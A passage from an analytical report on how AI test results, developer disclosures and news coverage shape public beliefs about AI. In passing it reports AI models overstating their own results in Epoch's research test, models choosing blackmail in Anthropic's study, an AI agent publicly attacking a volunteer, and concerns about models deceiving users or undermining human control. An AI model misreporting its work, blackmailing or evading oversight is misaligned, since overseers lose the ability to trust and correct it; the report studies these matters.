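The preference for first findings in health news suggests that the revision received less coverage than the first result, but no published count compares the two. At least one later account also missed that the estimate had changed from a slowdown to a speedup. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites the follow-up but describes the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged". METR had called it "a speedup of -18%", using the minus sign to mean less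 time. The reviewers probably read this as an 18% slowdown, which would be almost the same as the original 19%.

An outlet updating the 2025 story could also have used data that *Vibe Coding* describes from the company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster than their output. A developer can therefore finish a task sooner while the team gains less or loses time. This finding is more useful to most employers than either of METR's percentages, but it is harder to fit in a headline.

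### Two accounts of AI doing AI research

OpenAI has reported twice on how much AI speeds up its own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

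Between these reports, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

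Both accounts can be right, since finishing a task that a researcher has defined is easier than inventing a new method. Both also have weaknesses. OpenAI's rate depends on which tasks its staff hand over. If agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, and staff hand over equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 52%. If staff learn to hand over the easier kind four-fifths of the time, the rate rises to 68%, although the agents have not improved at either kind. Epoch's result is based on a single invention, and OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, before Epoch published.

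OpenAI's reports were easier to write about than Epoch's test. "Automated research intern" is a memorable phrase, the success rate had doubled since March, and there was an upcoming deadline. A reporter covering Epoch's test would first have to explain what a training method is. The test could still appeal to an outlet whose readers doubt the industry's claims, as demand-side accounts of media bias would predict.

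### The cases side by side

The first table compares the tests, and the second compares how their results reached the public. The coverage column gives a number only where someone has published a comparison of outlets.

| Result | What the researchers measured | Sample | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Whether chatbots would help plan an attack | Four platforms, one test each | Information was not new |
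| Hackenburg and colleagues | Changes in opinion and donations | 6,923 people | No advantage at human speed and length |
| Velez and colleagues | Change in opinion over eight weeks | 3,160 people | Open persuasion had a large effect |
| METR's 2025 trial | Time to finish coding tasks | 16 developers, 246 tasks | Experienced developers, early-2025 tools |
| METR's 2026 follow-up | Time to finish coding tasks | Original and new developers | Some developers withheld tasks |
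| OpenAI, November 2026 | Share of research tasks completed | Tasks that staff gave to agents | Success varied widely by task |
| Epoch AI | Share of a human method's gain | Two models, one method | A single problem |

| Result | Who released it | News hook | Extent of coverage | Did the caveat reach the headline or opening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Congressional investigators | Promised Senate hearings | 11 outlets in one comparison | Not in any of nine headlines |
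| Hackenburg and colleagues | University and government researchers | AI beat debating champions | No count | In the paper's abstract but not its title |
| Velez and colleagues | Political scientists | Covert persuasion had little effect | No count | Not in the paper's title |
| METR's 2025 trial | METR | AI slowed experts down | No count | Partly, in three news headlines |
| METR's 2026 follow-up | METR | A change of research method | No count | Not in METR's title |
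| OpenAI, November 2026 | The developer | Success rate doubled since March | No count | Hinted at by "jagged" in OpenAI's title |
| Epoch AI | Independent research group | AI fell short of a human invention | No count | Not in Epoch's title |

There are too few counts to rank the cases by how much coverage they received. A fair comparison would apply the same search to every result. For example, researchers could search one news database for every English-language item that names the organisation or lead author, mentions AI, and was published within 14 days of the result. They would then remove unrelated items and duplicates. Publishing the search terms and the date of the search would let others repeat the count.

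### Rival explanations

Even a large difference in coverage would not prove that editors prefer alarming results. The GAO test may have deserved the attention it received because the possible harm was serious. By Zaller's burglar-alarm standard, an editor should put a story about a chatbot that helps plan an attack ahead of one about a one-point change in opinion on economic policy.

Timing could also affect coverage. GAO dated its report 16 October but did not release it until 18 November, after the midterm elections had given Hassan's party control of the Senate. Hassan could therefore promise hearings as the incoming chair. OpenAI published its November report also on 18 November. If an outlet had room for only one AI story, it might have passed over OpenAI's, however interesting it was.

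Reporters may also trust some sources more than others. GAO is a nonpartisan public body, so a newsroom on a deadline can repeat its findings with less checking than it would give those of an unfamiliar research group. One way to test this is to compare the coverage of different GAO reports. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* came out two days after the report on the covert test, and its subtitle described AI as useful for both attack and defence. If the cybersecurity report received far less coverage, GAO's reputation could not fully explain the attention given to the covert test, although the reports also differ in subject and method.

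Finally, some results are easier to explain than others. Almost anyone can understand that a chatbot helped plan an attack, but readers need to understand confidence intervals and why missing tasks bias an average to make sense of METR's follow-up. The GAO result was alarming, important, well timed, official and easy to explain. Any of these qualities could account for its coverage, so it is impossible to tell from this case which of them did.

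### Why hand-picked cases can't give a rate

In cases like these, anyone can compare the original with the headline to see how a claim changed. The cases can also disprove sweeping claims. For example, the headlines about METR's first trial show that news headlines don't always drop a study's limits.

These seven cases cannot show how often something happens, because people tend to pick cases they have heard of. Such cases have already passed through many of the filters that a study of news selection is meant to measure. None of the seven is a routine safety test that found nothing wrong. Someone who wanted to blame the press could also choose different cases from someone who wanted to defend it, and both could describe their cases accurately.

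The sample is also small. None of the nine GAO headlines mentioned that the information was not new. But if 20% of all headlines about the report had mentioned it, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The nine were not a random sample, so they are even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

Papers that contain two contrasting results offer a fairer test. Every story about the experiment by Velez and colleagues draws on the same paper, so differences in source or publication date can't explain why a reporter leads with the 21-point result or the 1-point result. OpenAI's November report offers a similar choice between 79% and 25%. Researchers could collect many such papers and record which result each headline used. They would need to include papers in which the reassuring result was larger or more surprising, because otherwise they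 couldn't distinguish a preference for big effects from a preference for bad news.

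## What AI developers publish, and how publicity affects it

Journalists can choose only among the test results that someone releases, and a developer decides which of its own results to publish. Researchers have compared what companies advertise when they launch a model with what they put in its system card, and found gaps in both. Publicity can also influence these decisions, because an alarming result may bring a company attention or drive away customers.

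### The benchmarks that developers advertise

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers named in their main announcements of new models in 2025. Of the 139 releases they covered from the US, Europe and China, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark. The researchers left out system cards because they wanted to study what companies tell the general public.

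The researchers found 231 benchmarks in the developers' announcements. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Someone comparing two new models will therefore often find that their developers chose different tests.

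The percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because they give a benchmark that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared in dozens of releases. Baack and colleagues also report how many benchmarks appeared in two, three, four and five releases, and those counts imply that the 89 benchmarks that appeared only once make up at most about 13% of all the times a company highlighted a benchmark. Timing also explains some of the variety, since more than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025 and companies could not have used them for models released earlier that year.

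Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

The vaguest claims concern general knowledge. About three-quarters of the announcements cited at least one of the five most popular benchmarks in this category, but these tests cover much less than the label suggests. GPQA Diamond has questions only on chemistry, physics and biology, and was designed for research on how people can check answers that even experts struggle to verify. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. MMMU and MMLU-Pro aim to measure progress towards AI that matches the top 10% of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks, but the framework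 they rely on does not specify which adults or how many tasks.

Criticism of a benchmark does not seem to stop companies from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the test's appearances in company announcements came after that report.

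Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks to tell a story of progress and position themselves in the market. The counts fit this conclusion, but the researchers did not interview the people who chose the benchmarks. A company selling a coding model has a legitimate reason to highlight coding tests.

### How several companies can each announce a win

Suppose four developers have equally good models, and chance decides which model wins each of ten benchmarks. Any one developer has a 94% chance of winning at least one of them (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The chance that all four developers win at least one is

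1 − 4(3/4)¹⁰ + 6(2/4)¹⁰ − 4(1/4)¹⁰ = 0.78

About four times in five, every company could truthfully announce that its model was the best on at least one benchmark, but only one company could do so if they all had to report the same benchmark, chosen beforehand by someone else.

Real results are less random than this, because a clearly stronger model will win most tests. But companies have far more than ten benchmarks to choose from. They can also pick the test setup, as they did with ARC-AGI-3, or write the test themselves. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks of its own in 2025.

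A reporter can look for selective reporting by comparing an announcement with the same company's previous one. If a benchmark is missing from the new one, the reporter can ask the company for the score. Sometimes the company will have dropped the benchmark for an ordinary reason, such as earlier models already scoring close to full marks.

### What system cards leave out

A launch announcement is partly an advertisement, so system cards are a better guide to how open a developer is about safety. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It checked the reporting of each chemical or biological benchmark against STREAM, a list of what outsiders need to know to judge such a test. Two analysts independently rated most of the tests,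 and the companies' safety teams could object before the ratings became final.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three cards, and no card met the other seven. That count combines all three cards, and the reporting of any single test was much less complete. The best-reported test for Opus 4 met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19. For OpenAI's o3, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. The checklist came out after the cards, so the developers had not seen it. Reed and colleagues chose these three cards because they were among the most detailed available, so cards from less open companies would presumably have done worse.

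None of the cards gave an example question, a full account of how testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or a specific result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Small omissions can change the story. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version that requires the model to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reporter who relied on the system card could have written that the new model was no better at virology than the old one. (SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the card came out.)

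Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison slightly favors Gemini because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

These gaps weaken the most important claim, that a model is safe enough to release. A score supports that claim only if the developer explains what score would be dangerous, and why. In o3's card, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not specify what result would show that a model could do so. Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet have dangerous capabilities of this kind, although its scores were close to or above those of experts. Both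 companies may have been right, since answering questions about a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out. But the published results mostly don't show this, and a reporter who writes that a model "passed its safety tests" is relying on the developer's judgement.

### Results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025), written for the safety group FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish two sets of results for dangerous capabilities. Tests run before a company adds safeguards show what someone could do with the model if they bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. Tests run afterwards show whether the safeguards work. The paper found that OpenAI had reported both sets for o1, Anthropic only the results from before safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google only the results from after safeguards for Gemini 1.5. It found that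 DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

They also tested four models to show why both sets matter. They measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger its safeguards, then rewrote the questions as requests someone building a weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
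| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

If a news story reported only the knowledge scores, GPT-4o and o1 would seem equally worrying, even though GPT-4o was far more willing to help. o1 and Gemini would seem equally safe in a story that reported only refusals, but o1 would be more useful to anyone who defeated its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues call their work a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation, partly because they had no access to the models without safeguards.

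Their survey of companies describes models from 2024 and early 2025, and part of it was out of date when the post appeared in July 2025. They complained that OpenAI had not yet published a system card for o3, but OpenAI had released one in April. Anthropic's card for Opus 4 also gave some results with and without extra safeguards, including the prompt injection scores mentioned earlier.

### Is fear good marketing?

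Critics accuse Anthropic of promoting alarming results, which a developer might be expected to hide. The most prominent critic is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology. In October 2025, when Sacks was the White House's AI czar, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he had accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted to frighten governments into making rules that favour it.

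Sacks later made the same charge against the blackmail study. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result", that blackmail was "really the only logical result" in the scenario, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour in real use. The researchers did revise the prompts repeatedly, but blackmail cannot have been the only logical result, because some of the models rarely or never chose it. His claim about real use is also harder to maintain now that an AI agent has publicly attacked a volunteer who rejected its code.

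Sacks also accuses Anthropic of timing frightening studies to coincide with its product launches. The blackmail result came out with Claude Opus 4 in the system card, which is supposed to accompany the model. The fuller study of 16 models followed about a month later. Some studies will also appear near launches by chance. If a company launches a model every two months and publishes its studies on random dates, about a quarter of the studies will appear within a week of a launch. To show deliberate timing, a critic would need to list all of Anthropic's alarming studies, leave out the system cards, and find clearly more overlap with launches than chance would produce.

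Companies can benefit from warnings in other ways. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) cited experts who thought the companies wanted public favour and a say in their own regulation before the midterm elections and their stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms, such as the use of AI in war.

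Anthropic gives different reasons. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years. Before the launch of Opus 4, a product lead told Goldman that publishing its safety standards was part of a "race to the top", meant to push other developers to be safer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry could not win back public trust with "a glitzy marketing campaign" (Fortune, 2026). He thought people should criticise AI companies for failing to deliver their promised benefits instead of for "messaging and marketing".

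Some staff clearly believe the warnings. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade is more than 10%, but that the risk from current models is low. A company can still profit from a warning it believes, so sincerity does not settle the argument.

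Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public is a partial test of its candour about risk, since investors have less reason than lawmakers to welcome bad news. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Before the filing appeared, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that it would also list public fear of AI as an important business risk. If so, Anthropic recognised that fear can hurt sales. But companies disclose risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence of candour than it seems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger, which would fit a company that adjusts its message to its audience.

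The kind of bad news a company publishes would be better evidence of its motives. A report that a model schemes makes it sound powerful as well as dangerous, which may appeal to some customers. Anthropic's disclosure that Opus 4 was vulnerable to instructions hidden in web pages is harder to explain as marketing than the blackmail result, because it just makes the model sound defective. It would also help to know which results got a press briefing and which appeared only in the system card. A company that wanted mainly to inform people would also publish its prompts and the number of runs, as Anthropic did for the 16-model study but not for the original test.

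### Do lurid headlines discourage disclosure?

Goldman understandably worried that other companies would publish less. If two models have the same fault and only one developer reports it, only that developer gets the bad headlines. Press coverage can then hurt developers more for being open than for having dangerous models. The soft-regulator model described earlier leaves out this problem.

The best-known lapses came before the blackmail headlines of late May 2025, so they are not evidence of this. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April, explaining that it was not a frontier model, and Google had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its card. Commercial pressure to release models quickly could alone explain both cases.

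The record since then is mixed. Anthropic kept publishing alarming results, including the follow-up studies described earlier, but it has built its reputation on safety, and Goldman was concerned about its competitors. OpenAI had launched a website for its safety test results shortly before Goldman wrote. In November 2026 it went further and let Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work on its premises, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

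Embedded assessments give outsiders more access but also limit what they can publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week project. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the most serious problem is in an internal model, reporters will not learn about it from the published report.

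Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had also asked assessors to allow time for fixes before publication. This delay is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker, but it also lets a company announce the problem and the solution together. Nothing in these terms shows that OpenAI was reacting to headlines, since protecting trade secrets would be enough of a reason for them.

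No published study appears to have tested Goldman's prediction. Researchers could compare each developer's successive system cards and record which tests disappear. If headlines discourage disclosure, developers should be more likely to drop tests that led to embarrassing stories than tests that led to dull ones. The comparison would miss any tests that developers ran and never mentioned.

Disclosure laws make it harder for developers to say nothing about risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, and a summary may leave out details that reporters need, such as the prompts or the number of runs. Publication of much other research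 remains voluntary. Anthropic, for example, says it shares "some" of its findings on emerging risks on a company blog.

### What evaluators gain from coverage

Independent evaluators do not sell the models they test, but publicity can help them get the funding, access and influence they need. Their work has raised public awareness of AI risks, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For example, after METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models, some people in the field called for new regulation.

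Apollo Research keeps track of its press coverage. In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) noted that the BBC and Bloomberg had mentioned its demonstration of a model deceiving users under pressure. Apollo Research's *In the press* lists six articles from October 2026, including "The Myth of Safe AI" and one about the "Dark Mind of a Rogue Chatbot". None of the six titles suggests a reassuring result. Keeping track of coverage shows that Apollo values press attention, as most research organisations do, but it doesn't show that attention affects which tests Apollo runs or how it reports them.

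Apollo was also seeking a larger role at the time. In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators need the same access as a company's employees. The next day, Apollo's chief executive testified to a US Senate subcommittee about models that deceive people, as Hobbhahn (2026) describes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*. The OpenAI project followed in November. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September to admit outside evaluators, before the essay, the testimony and the October articles, so publicity may not explain why Apollo got the work.

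Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) accuses evaluators of using media pressure and government ties to make themselves overseers of the industry. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) notes attacks on some evaluators for their links to effective altruism. The Foundation's summary relies on evaluators' past jobs, political opinions and partners. These may be good reasons to check their work carefully, but they do not show that any test result is wrong.

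Evaluators also have a reason to soften their findings, because a developer can refuse them access in future. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but it could still lose access. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work.

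The simplest way for evaluators to guard against both kinds of bias is to commit, before they know the results, to publishing them. Apollo Research has named four claims it will assess, including whether models have tried to undermine human control during OpenAI's internal use, and has promised two reports that will also list the questions it could not answer. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo can publicly explain the limits OpenAI placed on its work. If some of the claims hold up and others don't, news coverage of the reports will show which findings reporters choose when the same evaluator publishes good and bad news together.

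## Surveys and experiments on what the public believes

News coverage can change which AI risks people think about, an effect media researchers call agenda-setting, or how likely or serious they judge those risks to be, without necessarily doing both. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of the rest. The title's "don't care" overstates the result, since AI could be a voter's third or fourth issue.

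### Agenda-setting

If the news sets the agenda for AI, people should most often fear the risks that reporters cover most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. This fits with Allaham and colleagues' finding that socioeconomic and environmental risks, which include job losses, were the most common kind in US coverage of AI harms. But the second most common fear, at 56%, was cognitive dependency, or relying on AI instead of thinking for oneself. The category that includes over-reliance received the smallest share of coverage in each of the six countries that Allaham and colleagues studied.

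Their sample ended in October 2024, so coverage of over-reliance may have grown before the survey. People can also notice this risk without the news. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report that 39% of Americans who use language models feel they are growing too dependent on them for answers. The match on job losses is also weak evidence of agenda-setting, because people would worry about their jobs without the coverage, and editors know this. A better test would track coverage and fears month by month to see which changed first.

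### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. One group saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential risk. Other groups saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all the headlines would have a similar writing style.

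Participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings. A dagger marks results that were still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and a dash means there is no comparable result.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
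|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| AI could cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.25 on a five-point scale, or about 6% of the scale's range. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in Study 1 it rose.

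Only one result supports the critics, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, and it narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple testing. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so without a correction, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce the fall. Its P-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect there is unlikely to be a fall of more than about 0.2.

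This is good evidence that individual readers are not distracted, but weaker evidence about agenda-setting. People can rate every risk as serious, while a front page or a parliamentary timetable has limited room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

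### Longer warnings and other frames

Hou and colleagues found strong evidence that reading several pages of catastrophe warnings made people more negative about AI. The Bayes factor was about 37 for a change in confidence in safety testing and about 147,000 for a change in opinions of AI's effect on society. A Bayes factor of 37 means the data were 37 times as probable with a change as without one. It measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change.

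The evidence was inconclusive on whether the warnings made people more worried about humans losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, so their participants read much more carefully than someone scrolling past a headline.

Campaigners have also run experiments. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They think extinction warnings have failed to produce lasting public action. They wanted messages that mobilise people, so the results do not show whether any message made people's beliefs more accurate.

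A strong effect on how readers rate an article can also be mistaken for an effect on what they believe. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) gave people positive or negative newspaper articles about robots that work alongside factory staff. The framing explained about 38% of the variation in how readers rated the articles, so they noticed it, but changing their opinion of the robots is harder. Some older evidence suggests that framing can affect policy preferences. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which presenting AI as progress increased support for related policies and presenting it as a risk reduced support.

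Hou and colleagues measured opinions in a single session, and Hoes and Gilardi did not report questioning people again later, so neither study shows how long the effects lasted. This could matter more than their initial size. Suppose a batch of stories raises someone's rating by *e*, a share *r* of the rise remains a week later, and the person reads a similar batch every week. The total rise approaches

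*e* / (1 − *r*)

If each rise were the 0.25 points that Hoes and Gilardi found, the total would be 0.5 with half of each rise remaining and 2.5 with 90% remaining, which is more than half the length of a five-point scale. Real effects would probably shrink with repetition, so 2.5 is too high. Questioning people again after a week could show whether the effect of coverage is likely to build up or fade.

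### What the polls show

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinions of AI are rare. One of the better series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

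| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew worded its question differently in 2021, describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. That difference cannot explain the jump in concern, which came between 2022 and 2023, when the wording was the same. Since 2023, concern has hardly changed among adults overall, but Pew Research Center (2026) reports that it has kept rising among people under 30.

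Answers to other questions have changed more recently. In polling by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026 (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, ending two years of gradual improvement (Gallup, 2026). The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

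Answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, while 27% of voters in Jain's poll thought extinction from AI was likely. Both figures could be accurate, since people can be concerned about a disaster they consider unlikely. But in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were concerned that any technology would end the human race. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that some technology will, so beliefs about AI alone can't explain why Quinnipiac's figure is higher. One reason may be that people agree more readily with Quinnipiac's "potentially threaten" than with YouGov's "cause the end of".

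A reporter could use these surveys to write either that nearly three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival or that barely a quarter expect extinction. Polls on AI are therefore open to the same selective reporting as AI evaluations.

### Why worry and coverage can rise together

The jump in concern that Pew measured came in the months after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov and colleagues found that AI coverage grew about sixfold over roughly the same period and included more warnings. The coverage may have raised concern, but so may changes in AI itself and in people's experience of it. Many Americans tried a chatbot for the first time that year, and some could see it doing part of their job.

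Use of language models has kept growing. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used one in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share using ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023. But it found in February that 51% of adults did not use chatbots. The two surveys may differ because people disagree about what counts as using a language model. If researchers can't measure use reliably, they will struggle to separate its effect from that of the news.

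Public worry may also shape news coverage. Demand-side accounts of media bias predict that outlets will publish more worrying stories when they see worried readers clicking on them. Worry also differs by party. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious, according to *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Both groups have access to the same AI models, so the models' abilities alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in news coverage might explain it, but so might differences in party loyalty or trust in government.

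Timing could help separate these causes. If a pollster questions a new random sample every day and a major story about an AI test breaks during the survey, researchers can compare answers from before and after the story. AI models and people's use of them change little in two days, so a sudden shift in opinion would probably come from the news. The method would fail if a new model came out on the same day as the story, and developers publish many of their test results on release days.

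### The expectations gap

In October 2026, Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a rare comparison of survey responses from the public and from people who work with AI every day. 91% of responding Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

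A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) ("A study of differing expectations of AI progress by 2030"), reports that in August the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from an opt-in online panel, and that 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. Both groups judged when AI could match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They largely agreed about what AI could already do.

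That agreement suggests that the news had not badly misled the public about AI's present abilities. If it had, the public's answers should have differed sharply from those of people who build the models. But the questions covered broad tasks, and someone could know that AI writes good emails and still think that a chatbot had blackmailed a real engineer. People who use AI at work may also have learned about its abilities from experience, whatever the news reported.

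The disagreement about 2030 does not measure distortion either. Anthropic employees may have seen unreleased models, whereas distortion concerns only published results. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and employees who own shares have a financial reason to hope for it. The public's forecast may turn out to be more accurate. Sacher and colleagues suggest that the two groups have had different experiences of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic employees and 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

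The researchers excluded US adults who answered "don't know" (12% to 21%, depending on the question), which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. If they had counted these people as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the share expecting one would have been between 31% and 34% instead of 39%. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, and the share had risen from 39% to 44%. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly warned about advanced AI. The rise could be a response to the model, the warnings or the coverage of either.

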